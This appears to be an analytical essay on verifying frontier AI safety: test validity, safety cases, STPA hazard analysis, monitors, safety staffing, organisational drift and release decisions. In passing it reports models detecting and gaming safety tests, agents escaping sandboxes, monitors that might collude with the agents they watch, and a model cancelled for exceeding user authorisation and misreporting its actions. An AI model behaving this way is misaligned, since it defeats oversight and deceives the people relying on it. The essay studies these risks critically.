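Developers can protect a check by keeping it out of training, and Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Mature companies are good at the discipline this rule requires, which includes confirming for each training run that the reward has no access to what the check relies on. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar lapse at Anthropic, which suggests that the rule is hard to follow in practice. A milder version of the problem remains even when developers follow the rule. When a model fails a safety test, its developer naturally changes the training and tries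 again. If the developer repeats this often enough, it will get a version that passes, but it may not know whether it has fixed the behaviour in general or only in that test.

### Why more tests do not solve the problem

The 3/p rule assumes that tests are a representative sample of use. If a million test conversations contain no failures, the rule gives 95% confidence that the failure rate in conversations like those is below three in a million. This result applies to real conversations only if the model fails at the same rate in them as in the tests. For an aircraft pump, engineers can come close to ensuring matching failure rates by reproducing the heat, load and vibration of flight, because no other conditions affect the pump.

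Now suppose a model misbehaves only when it does not detect a possible test, and in 96% of test runs it does detect one. Only 40,000 of the million conversations then show how it behaves the rest of the time. The limit rises from three in a million to 75 in a million, so the evidence is 25 times weaker than it looks. This is a deliberately bad case, because a model that detects a possible test does not always conclude that it is being tested or change its behaviour. But more tests reduce only the error that comes from chance. If the model detected every test, even a billion clean results would reveal nothing about its behaviour at other times.

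Training against the tests breaks the same assumption in another way. The rule assumes that the tests could have found failures. A developer that keeps retraining until the failures disappear will always end with a clean result, which is therefore little evidence of how the model behaves in conversations outside the test set. New tests can restore some of the evidence, provided the developer does not train on them too and the model cannot recognise them.

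### Safety cases

Other industries also have systems they cannot test as thoroughly as they need to. In 1965, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases, which let engineers combine test results with other reasons for confidence. Many industries have since adopted them. Researchers and companies have begun to write safety cases for AI, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this work has left out much of the original method.

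Aerospace engineers start the safety case when development begins and revise it until the system goes out of service. An engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. AI developers mostly start the safety case with a finished model, and argue that it is safe because they looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find enough to worry about. This argument can be no stronger than the tests, which the model may recognise. Feakins and colleagues also criticise an AI safety case template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They fear "paper safety", in which a document serves as formal approval for a decision somebody has already made.

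A fuller safety case would make a developer justify its choices before training, including the design of the network and what to leave out of the training data. According to press reports cited in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has a design that lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Under the aerospace approach, OpenAI would have had to weigh the loss of oversight against the gain in performance before building the model.

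The critics also think AI researchers underestimate how much organisations matter. They read an earlier paper as treating a developer's culture as relevant only to the safety of weak systems, and they object that a strong and poorly understood system needs a safe organisation around it even more. Their argument supports the view that organisational maturity is necessary.

Their criticism of existing AI safety cases is convincing, but it is less clear that a fuller safety case would work. An aerospace engineer can argue from a design decision to its effect, such as from the thickness of a part to the load it can carry. AI developers have no comparable knowledge of how training decisions affect behaviour. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer could document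 every decision from the first day and still be unable to predict how its model would act in a new situation. Anthropic's August risk report used details of training as evidence, but Jurkovic and colleagues still found it far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

### Analysing the whole system

Another approach is to assume that the model may misbehave and examine everything around it. Engineers in aviation, rail, defence and other fields use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangerous interactions between machines, software and people. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a hypothetical AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and can read the company's confidential code.

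In the first of the analysis's four stages, the analyst lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. Here one loss is the theft of the code, and one dangerous condition is that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. Reversing that condition gives the rule that the agent must not send such data out. A general-purpose model lacks a specification, and the method produces part of one by deriving such rules.

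The analyst then draws a map of who or what controls what. Mylius's map shows the staff who can shut the agent down, the software that passes its work to monitors, and a person who inspects suspicious results. In the third stage, the analyst takes each command on the map and asks how it could cause harm. The company might never give the command, give it when it should not, give it at the wrong moment, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time. For instance, staff might shut the agent down only after it has begun sending out code. In the last stage, the analyst looks for causes, such as an alert that reached nobody in time.

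This method's great advantage is that the analyst does not need to understand the inside of the model. It also suits the accidents that AI companies have had. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, a supposedly closed test environment was connected to the internet. The third stage requires the analyst to ask what would happen if the isolation was missing, which would have given someone a reason to check the connection. In work unrelated to AI safety, two Google engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of the company's services. Google concluded that earlier knowledge of the faults they found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

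When Mylius wrote, the leading developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method of looking for hazards. STPA is one such method, and it costs little compared with training a model, so a company that wanted to mature could easily start with it.

Even so, this kind of analysis lists ways a system could fail without showing how likely each one is. It also relies on safeguards that may weaken. Mylius's analysis includes the possibility that the human inspector judges malicious work to be trustworthy, which becomes more likely as models do work that fewer people can follow.

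### Using a component that nobody can verify

Aviation already depends on pilots, whom nobody can formally verify. No one has a complete specification of what a pilot should do or a diagram of what each part of a pilot's brain is for, and pilots know when an examiner is watching. Airlines still trust them with hundreds of lives. Airlines test pilots repeatedly in simulators, put two in the cockpit, and record what happens on each flight. On some jets, computers also stop pilots from exceeding the aircraft's limits.

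The example of pilots is a good reason to think a system can be usable without a proof. But airlines have a century of experience with pilots, and next year's recruits will be much like last year's, whereas Anthropic replaced its leading model after ten weeks. Pilots' mistakes are also mostly independent, while every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a request that defeats one copy will probably defeat the others. Aviation has still sometimes relied too heavily on its assumptions about pilots, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

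Staged release is the closest thing AI companies have to a probationary period. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners, and Google initially offered Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology wants controls to depend less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live data and permission that a developer has to keep renewing. Its argument is strong because early customers use the model for real work, so there is no test for the model to detect. If a developer released a model for the first 1% of a billion conversations, a failure that occurs once in ten million would have a 63% chance of appearing at least once. But somebody would have to notice it, and the first failure would happen to a real person. Early customers, especially vetted ones, may also use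 the model differently from later ones.

Developers can watch for failures with monitors, which are usually other AI models that read an agent's actions and reasoning and can stop it. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models can often detect tests, and it now supplements fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In principle, monitoring can achieve a level of safety that testing cannot. If an agent does something harmful once in ten million conversations and a monitor catches 99% of cases, only one harmful act per billion conversations gets through.

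That calculation assumes that the monitor is no worse at catching these cases than others, and the same kind of assumption misled people about separately written software. A monitor from the same developer may have learned to overlook the same things as the agent. One monitor in Mylius's example is a second copy of the agent and might cooperate with it. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Monitors also create work for people. Developers already use models to screen training environments and watch training runs, and human reviewers look at only part of what those models flag, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

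## How many people work on safety in AI companies?

AI companies need people to read monitoring alerts, build realistic tests and investigate incidents. The leading developers mostly do not say how many people they employ for this work, so outsiders have had to estimate.

### The published counts

Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate of how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her figures: about 373 people worked on it full-time, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. Mentat objects that nobody has defined "safety", so the total may combine teams that do quite different work.

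For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked the companies for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each team that mainly does safety research, counting each person once. Of the five companies that replied, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team working on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, rather than on longer-term research. OpenAI named eight teams and projects, Anthropic named four "and more", and Meta named two. The published responses contain no answer from Google DeepMind.

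These companies presumably know how many people work on each of their teams. They may have an innocent reason for not publishing the numbers, such as hiding their priorities from rivals, but without them nobody outside the companies can check Olson's estimate.

The figures published in autumn 2026 cover whole companies. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September. Even if the roughly 170 people left over in Olson's count had all worked at Anthropic and none at Google DeepMind, they would make up only 3.2% of that workforce. Anthropic has probably hired more safety staff since March, so this percentage is more useful for showing how quickly such a count goes out of date than for estimating the current share.

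### Publications and job postings

Two other studies used material that companies had put online. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model then classified each one by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell markedly at Anthropic, though the margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did.

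Finke was surprised by Anthropic's decline and suggested that the product side of the company might have become more vocal. One reader of Finke's post on a discussion forum pointed out that the count had missed a separate alignment site where Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work in the natural sciences, which lowers its safety share for reasons unrelated to its language models.

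The same reader's more basic objection was that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company has 20 safety projects and 180 capability projects, and publishes ten of each. Safety would make up half of its publications but only a tenth of its projects. Finke's method could still detect a change over time if companies' publishing habits had stayed the same, but they probably have not.

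In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) of the research group Epoch AI sorted the leading developers' job openings in early March by type of work. Sales and related work made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Research of every kind made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. They gave no separate share for safety. OpenAI's 21 openings for designing its own chips were 3% of its total, which implies roughly 700 openings, with about 50 in research and 200 in sales and related work.

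Job postings are an imperfect guide to staffing, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, because one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. But if hiring follows roughly this pattern, the safety share of a company's staff can fall while its safety team grows. For example, a company with 1,000 employees, 50 of them in safety, might hire another 1,000 and put 20 of those in safety. The safety team would grow by 40%, but its share of staff would fall from 5% to 3.5%.

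That drop would not necessarily mean the company tested its models less well, since hiring more salespeople does not add faults to a model. More customers do bring more kinds of use, and so more ways for the model to fail. Still, it is better to compare the size of a safety team with the number of people who build the model than with the company's total headcount.

### Who counts as safety staff?

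The chip industry's ratio of about one verification engineer to one designer counts only the people working on a design, not the company's sales force or lawyers. Olson's 3.4% is a share of all employees, so comparing it with the chip ratio is misleading.

The two figures also cover different kinds of work. Most chip verification engineers check that ordinary functions work, such as whether a divider divides correctly. The closest work at an AI company is checking whether its coding assistant writes programs that run, or whether a new model answers questions worse than the old one did, but few people would call the employees who do this safety staff.

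Nobody has published the numbers needed for a fair comparison, but an invented company with 1,000 employees can show how much the definition of safety staff matters. It has 35 safety researchers and evaluators, close to Olson's share, and 65 people in abuse prevention and security. Another 100 test products and measure the model's quality, 300 build the models, and the remaining 500 work in sales, administration and other roles.

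| Who counts as a checker | People | Share of all staff | Checkers per 100 builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers and evaluators | 35 | 3.5% | 12 |
| Also abuse prevention and security | 100 | 10% | 33 |
| Also product testing and model quality | 200 | 20% | 67 |

The same company can truthfully report that 3.5% or 20% of its staff check its models, depending on how it defines checking. On the broadest definition, it has two checkers for every three builders, which is not far below the chip industry's average. Real companies may have many more or many fewer testers.

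It is hard to decide whether security staff should count as safety staff. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July, the people best placed to prevent it were probably those who built and secured the environments. A count of only alignment researchers would leave them out. But most of a security team's work, such as protecting staff passwords, is the same at any large company, and counting all of it would make a firm look safer than it is. Alignment research is also hard to classify, because it has commercial value too, since a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell.

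People outside the safety teams also do some safety work. Similarly, chip designers spend about half their time on verification. If the invented company's 300 builders spent a tenth of their time looking for dangerous behaviour, they would add the equivalent of 30 full-time people and nearly double the narrow count, but their checks would be less independent than a separate tester's.

Reorganisations make counts by team name even less reliable. OpenAI listed Preparedness first among its safety teams in the institute's survey, then dissolved that team in late July. 龙 writes in *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*, a summary of a Financial Times report, that senior staff in other teams took over its duties, with different people responsible for areas such as biological security and cybersecurity. The company had reorganised nearly five times that year. Someone counting by team name would record the loss of the whole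 team, even if every member still did the same job. They would also miss a real loss if a company kept a team's name but moved its best people elsewhere.

The broad definition is fairer for comparing AI with chips, but the narrow one is more useful for judging whether anyone is looking for the worst faults. Product testers mostly find problems customers would complain about. They are much less likely to discover that a model can help make a biological weapon or behaves differently when nobody is watching. An AI company could have as many checkers as a chip maker and still assign very few of them to look for such faults.

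### How new the staff are

Fast growth is a problem for safety even if a company hires safety staff at the same rate as everyone else. If a company grows from N0 to N1 employees in a year, at most N0 of the people there at the end were there at the start, so the share with less than a year at the company is at least 1 − N0/N1. The share is higher if any of the original employees left, because newer people replaced them.

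The 2023 figures come from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, and Anthropic's 2024 figures come from Contrary Research. Anthropic's latest figures are from its stock market registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). *OpenAI*, a November 2025 organisation chart by Palazzolo and Muppidi, put the company's staff at more than 3,000. Palazzolo's July 2026 update, also titled *OpenAI*, put it at roughly 4,500.

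| Company and period | Staff at start | Staff at end | Minimum share of newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February to late 2023 | 375 | 770 | 51% |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 85 | 300 | 72% |
| Anthropic, 2024 to November | 300 | 950 | 68% |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 to September 2026 | 940 | 5,300 | 82% |
| OpenAI, November 2025 to July 2026 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 33% |

Anthropic's 82% covers 21 months, so the share of staff in their first year has to be estimated. If the company grew by a constant percentage each month, it had about 1,970 employees in September 2025, and at least 63% of its present staff have been there for less than a year. If it added the same number of people each month, the minimum is 47%. At most 300 of the 5,300 employees, or 6%, have been there since 2023.

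OpenAI's 33% covers less than eight months. It may be slightly too high, because "more than 3,000" could mean 3,300, which would make it 27%. The company planned to grow much faster. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in March that OpenAI intended to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000 by the end of the year, mostly in product development, engineering, research and sales. If it did, at least 62% of its staff would have been there for 13 months or less. But Palazzolo's July figure was no higher than March's, so OpenAI may have fallen behind its plan.

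New employees are not necessarily inexperienced. Dario Amodei told an interviewer in November 2024 that Anthropic concentrated on hiring senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast. According to Contrary Research, the company had by then slowed its hiring to maintain quality, and Amodei summed up the policy as "Talent density beats talent mass". Anthropic's staff has since grown more than fivefold.

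But skilled newcomers still have to learn what has gone wrong at their company, which warnings have mattered and why inconvenient checks exist. They usually learn this from colleagues who were there at the time. Anthropic now has at least 4.6 people who joined after 2024 for each one who joined earlier. Companies new to chip design have had a similar difficulty.

Growth can also change what staff care about. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that it had a safety team before it had a product. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision. Five sources are thin evidence about a company of more than 5,000 people,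 but their account fits what one would expect after such growth.

Organisational maturity is supposed to solve this problem. A company that already has written processes can absorb many newcomers fairly safely, but AI companies have to write theirs while most of their staff are new, and rewrite them as the models change. The designers of the software maturity model allowed ten years or more for such work. Anthropic is five years old, and few of its staff have been there for even two years.

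### Can AI tools make up for small teams?

A small safety team can check far more with AI than without it, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts showed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that one of its most capable reasoning models monitors all standard use of coding agents inside the company. The model reads each whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and alerts staff to actions that may go against the user's intentions or break the company's security rules. OpenAI also has a project called Automating Alignment. If tools like these keep improving, 200 people could do checking that would once have taken thousands, and a low headcount would be less worrying.

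However, the same tools also speed up the people who build the models. METR estimates a nearly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. If AI doubles the developers' output but makes safety staff only one and a half times as productive, the safety team has to grow by a third to keep up. It is unclear which group gains more, but deciding whether an ambiguous action was dangerous still takes human judgement.

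Automated monitoring also creates work for people, which grows in proportion to the number of actions the agents take. Suppose a company's agents take 100 million actions a day and a monitor flags one in 10,000. Reading the resulting 10,000 alerts, at five minutes each, would take about 104 people working eight hours. The company can have another model sort the alerts first, but then it relies on that model not to discard the important ones.

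In *The future of the firm*, OpenAI employees Asirvatham and Mokski, giving their own views, consider how AI might enter a company's organisation chart "beneath, beside, and between us". In such a company, a count of human employees would leave out much of the work of building and checking models.

Headcount is most informative when it is close to zero. Two or three people cannot run the range of tests described in a 200-page system card, and the Future of Life Institute separately found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Above some minimum, headcount is much less informative. Chip projects, for example, more than doubled their verification staff in fifteen years without getting more chips right first time. One reader of Finke's post even argued that the world would be slightly safer without any of these safety teams, because none of their work could prevent a catastrophe and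 their absence would make it easier to get the companies shut down. That view is extreme, but it cannot be refuted by counting staff, which measures effort and not results.

Safety researchers also need computing power, and they compete for it with colleagues building the next product. Some people at Google DeepMind had told Finke that they found it harder to get resources or permission to publish. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. Neither figure separates safety work from the rest, but the share of computing devoted to safety would probably be a better guide to the company's priorities than the share of staff.

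## Can safety staff stop a release?

A company can employ hundreds of safety researchers and still release a model that most of them consider dangerous. Their influence depends on whether they can delay a launch and who can overrule them. Sociologists have studied such questions for decades in nuclear plants, on aircraft carriers and at NASA, but disagree about how much safety good organisation can achieve.

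### Can good organisation prevent disasters?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the pessimistic answer from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Other instruments seemed to show that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

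In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents like this are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another too quickly for anyone to stop and think. Extra safety devices are an unreliable remedy because each one adds new interactions, and the valve at Three Mile Island was itself a safety device. Perrow also thought that such systems need two incompatible kinds of authority, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict obedience to a central plan.

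Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to do dangerous work safely, which they called high-reliability organisations. On US Navy aircraft carriers, young crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck and have few serious accidents. Rank governs routine work, but when the deck is busy, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor can halt a landing. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who worked with Roberts, described members of these organisations as treating small failures as signs of larger ones and distrusting simple explanations.

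Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the US military's handling of nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to support the Berkeley school. But Sagan found many near misses, which the organisations involved had often explained away instead of learning from. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better.

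The theories are partly compatible, because Perrow denied that good organisation could eliminate accidents, while the Berkeley group showed that it could make them rare. That is enough for carriers, since a navy can survive losing a jet, but it would not be enough for an AI company if a single accident could be catastrophic. Carrier crews also repeat much the same operation thousands of times, an advantage that AI companies lack.

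The 2023 forum post *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* considers how an AI company might become a high-reliability organisation. Its author found few good examples outside nuclear power, aviation and the navy. Some hospitals have tried to copy them, and one American group, Genesis Health System, reported a large fall in serious safety events after eight years of changes to its management and culture. The author was unsure whether to believe the figures. Hospitals also have clearer feedback than AI companies, because staff can see when a patient comes to harm.

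### What happened before the Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation of why organisations fail, based on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. The designers had intended that hot gas would never damage the rings, but engineers found that it had after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed the damage and concluded that the ring had enough safety margin to hold, so the flights continued. Damage appeared again on later flights, and the engineers became more willing to accept it each time the seals held.

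On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched, the forecast was below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the cold would make the boosters' rubber seals work too slowly. The company at first advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest shuttle flight so far. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, which was patchy. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

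Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed the launch was safe. She attributed that belief to the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a breach of safety rules because earlier breaches did no visible harm. Barkett and colleagues, who apply her theory to AI companies, emphasise that NASA originally expected engineers to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 expected those who wanted to wait to show that it was unsafe.

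Vaughan's theory is less fatalistic than Perrow's, since a company can change its culture more easily than the physics of a reactor. Reform is still difficult, because the people inside a drifting organisation usually cannot tell that it is drifting. NASA reorganised its safety work after *Challenger*, but in 2003 it lost the shuttle *Columbia* after years of accepting another kind of damage, caused by foam breaking off the fuel tank.

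### Are AI companies drifting?

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind this kind of drift and think all four are at work in AI companies:

- **Production pressure.** Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle to the next launch.
- **False assurance from past success.** A model passes its tests and causes no disaster, so the company trusts both the model and the tests.
- **Structural secrecy.** Safety, product and leadership teams work apart, so warnings may not reach the people who decide. At Three Mile Island, operators had for years handled small faults with workarounds they did not report.
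- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Outside checkers come to rely on the company they check, as the FAA did with Boeing and the 737 MAX.

They also think AI companies are in a worse position than NASA or Boeing, which at least began with mature procedures.

Barkett and colleagues draw their evidence from three disasters: *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. They chose these because investigators had documented them so thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. If ten of 1,000 organisations with dangerous technologies had a disaster, and all ten had drifted beforehand, the risk for a drifting organisation would depend on how many of the others had also drifted. If 500 had, the risk would be about 2%; if only ten had, it would be 50%. We could not find out which is true by studying only the ten disasters. They also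 cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. That makes drift look common, which if anything suggests that most drifting organisations do not have a disaster soon.

They propose that a better test of AI companies is how the companies revise their safety policies. Revisions that follow new information about safety suggest that a company is learning, while revisions that follow competitive events and loosen the rules over time suggest that it is drifting. Revisions since 2025 show both patterns.

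### Who makes the decision?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, leaves release decisions to management. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the chief executive, or someone he appoints, can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse his decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that this committee could halt a release even if the model had passed the company's own thresholds. The committee therefore has a real veto, but its board members rely on staff to tell them about problems. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the committee also oversaw the company's review of the Hugging Face attack, and that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, took part in the review.

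Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model, and must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members own no shares in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors. The officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, because he shares the decision. But the officer that year, Jared Kaplan, was also a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, so he was responsible for both improving the models and judging whether they were safe enough.

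Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a warning threshold, internal committees such as the AGI Safety Council review the plan for dealing with it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many of a committee's members come from safety teams, or what happens when members disagree.

At all three companies, the researchers who test a model can advise against releasing it, but more senior people decide. Managers also make the final decision at chip companies, but they bear more of the cost of a mistake. In aviation, the regulator makes the final decision.

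### How the pledges to pause have changed

The early safety frameworks contained fairly firm promises. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The same year, OpenAI's first framework barred the company from releasing a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards.

Both companies later added conditions that depend on their competitors. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind similarly warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt them.

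In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its general promise to stop if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It also separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. TIME reported that the company would now delay development only if it considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told the magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. Anthropic also argued that its capability thresholds were harder to assess than it had expected.

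The argument about competitors is serious. If the most careful company pauses, its customers may move to less careful ones, and it may lose influence over how the industry develops. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will stop. The natural solution is for them to slow down together. Constantin reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for this and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed the plan.

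These revisions look more like drift than learning by the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, since the companies loosened their rules and cited competition. But they don't fit Vaughan's account very well, because NASA's engineers changed their standard without noticing, while the AI companies changed theirs openly and gave reasons. Outsiders can criticise an open revision more easily, but training staff to notice drift would do little to prevent one, because the executives already know what they are giving up.

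### Did a rule bind OpenAI in August 2026?

OpenAI provided the best recent evidence on the other side. On 7 August, it said it "cannot rule out" that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. That level includes models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model because of cyber risk.

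Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Many tasks involving Astra remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

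It is therefore roughly right that OpenAI paused a large training run under its own framework, with two corrections. OpenAI described the largest run as "planned", so it seems to have postponed the run rather than interrupted it. It also attributed the wider slowdown to both Astra and the attack on Hugging Face, and wrote that it needed an approach beyond the current framework. The framework clearly affected the work on Astra, but the other pauses look more like management decisions after an alarming month.

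It is also debatable whether OpenAI did everything the framework required. The April 2025 version requires the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI slowed Astra but let some of its training continue under the strictest controls. In its defence, it had not established that Astra was at that level and was acting on the possibility that it was. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* reports a former biology laboratory worker's account that managers there usually argued for the lowest safety category they could justify, whereas OpenAI took precautions for a higher level than it had established.

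The pause was expensive for OpenAI, which estimated that its new monitoring alone uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. The Chinese business outlet Yicai noted that investors were already disappointed with the company's growth, and that its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second. The same article reports that some commenters doubted OpenAI's motives, because outsiders could not check whether the safeguards had improved and a company could use a "safety pause" to explain a training run that was going badly. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule that out, though the attack on Hugging Face was real and gave the company an obvious reason to stop.

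One of OpenAI's new rules resembles the practice on an aircraft carrier. When the monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas NASA's managers had put it on those who wanted to stop. The rule covers training and internal tests, but not the decision to release a model. OpenAI did not explain what happens if the teams disagree.

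The measures did not prevent another escape. OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use with its most capable models from 20 September after a sandboxed model reached the internet, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a digest of a report in The Verge. Pausing after an escape is better than not pausing, but the escape shows that OpenAI had restarted work before its containment was good enough.

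### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Later that month, OpenAI abandoned the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been planned for October and was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, however, it was less likely than its predecessor to stay within the limits of what users had authorised, and less accurate in reporting what it had done, according to Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The timing was embarrassing, because the news came a day before the company's annual developer conference (AFP, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*).

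The cancellation is good evidence that a failed safety test can stop a release at a company under heavy commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence that safety staff can stop one against management's wishes, because OpenAI has not said who made the decision or whether anyone opposed it.

This was also a fairly easy case. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier, so it still had a new model to sell. Customers do not want an agent that ignores their instructions and then misreports its actions. A model that pleased its users but endangered other people would be a harder test, particularly if a rival had just released something better.

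Pausing is also difficult for reasons that have little to do with profit. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, written by someone who has worked as a manager, points out that a company has to find something for its researchers to do during a pause. If it has no plan, they may fear for their jobs and press for a restart, or carry on making models more capable without much supervision. Those who disagree with the pause can take their knowledge to a competitor. The article therefore argues that a company should agree with its staff in advance how a pause would work, and that stopping has to be a real possibility every time the company builds a stronger model. OpenAI had at least part of such a plan in August, when it gave safety and alignment projects priority in moving to the new secure systems.

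### Should safety staff work inside the research division?

OpenAI made these decisions under a new structure. In July 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Jain took over as interim head. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Preparedness team, which OpenAI dissolved later that month, had already been through several leaders. Its first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to other work, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later stepped down (Obsolete, *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*).

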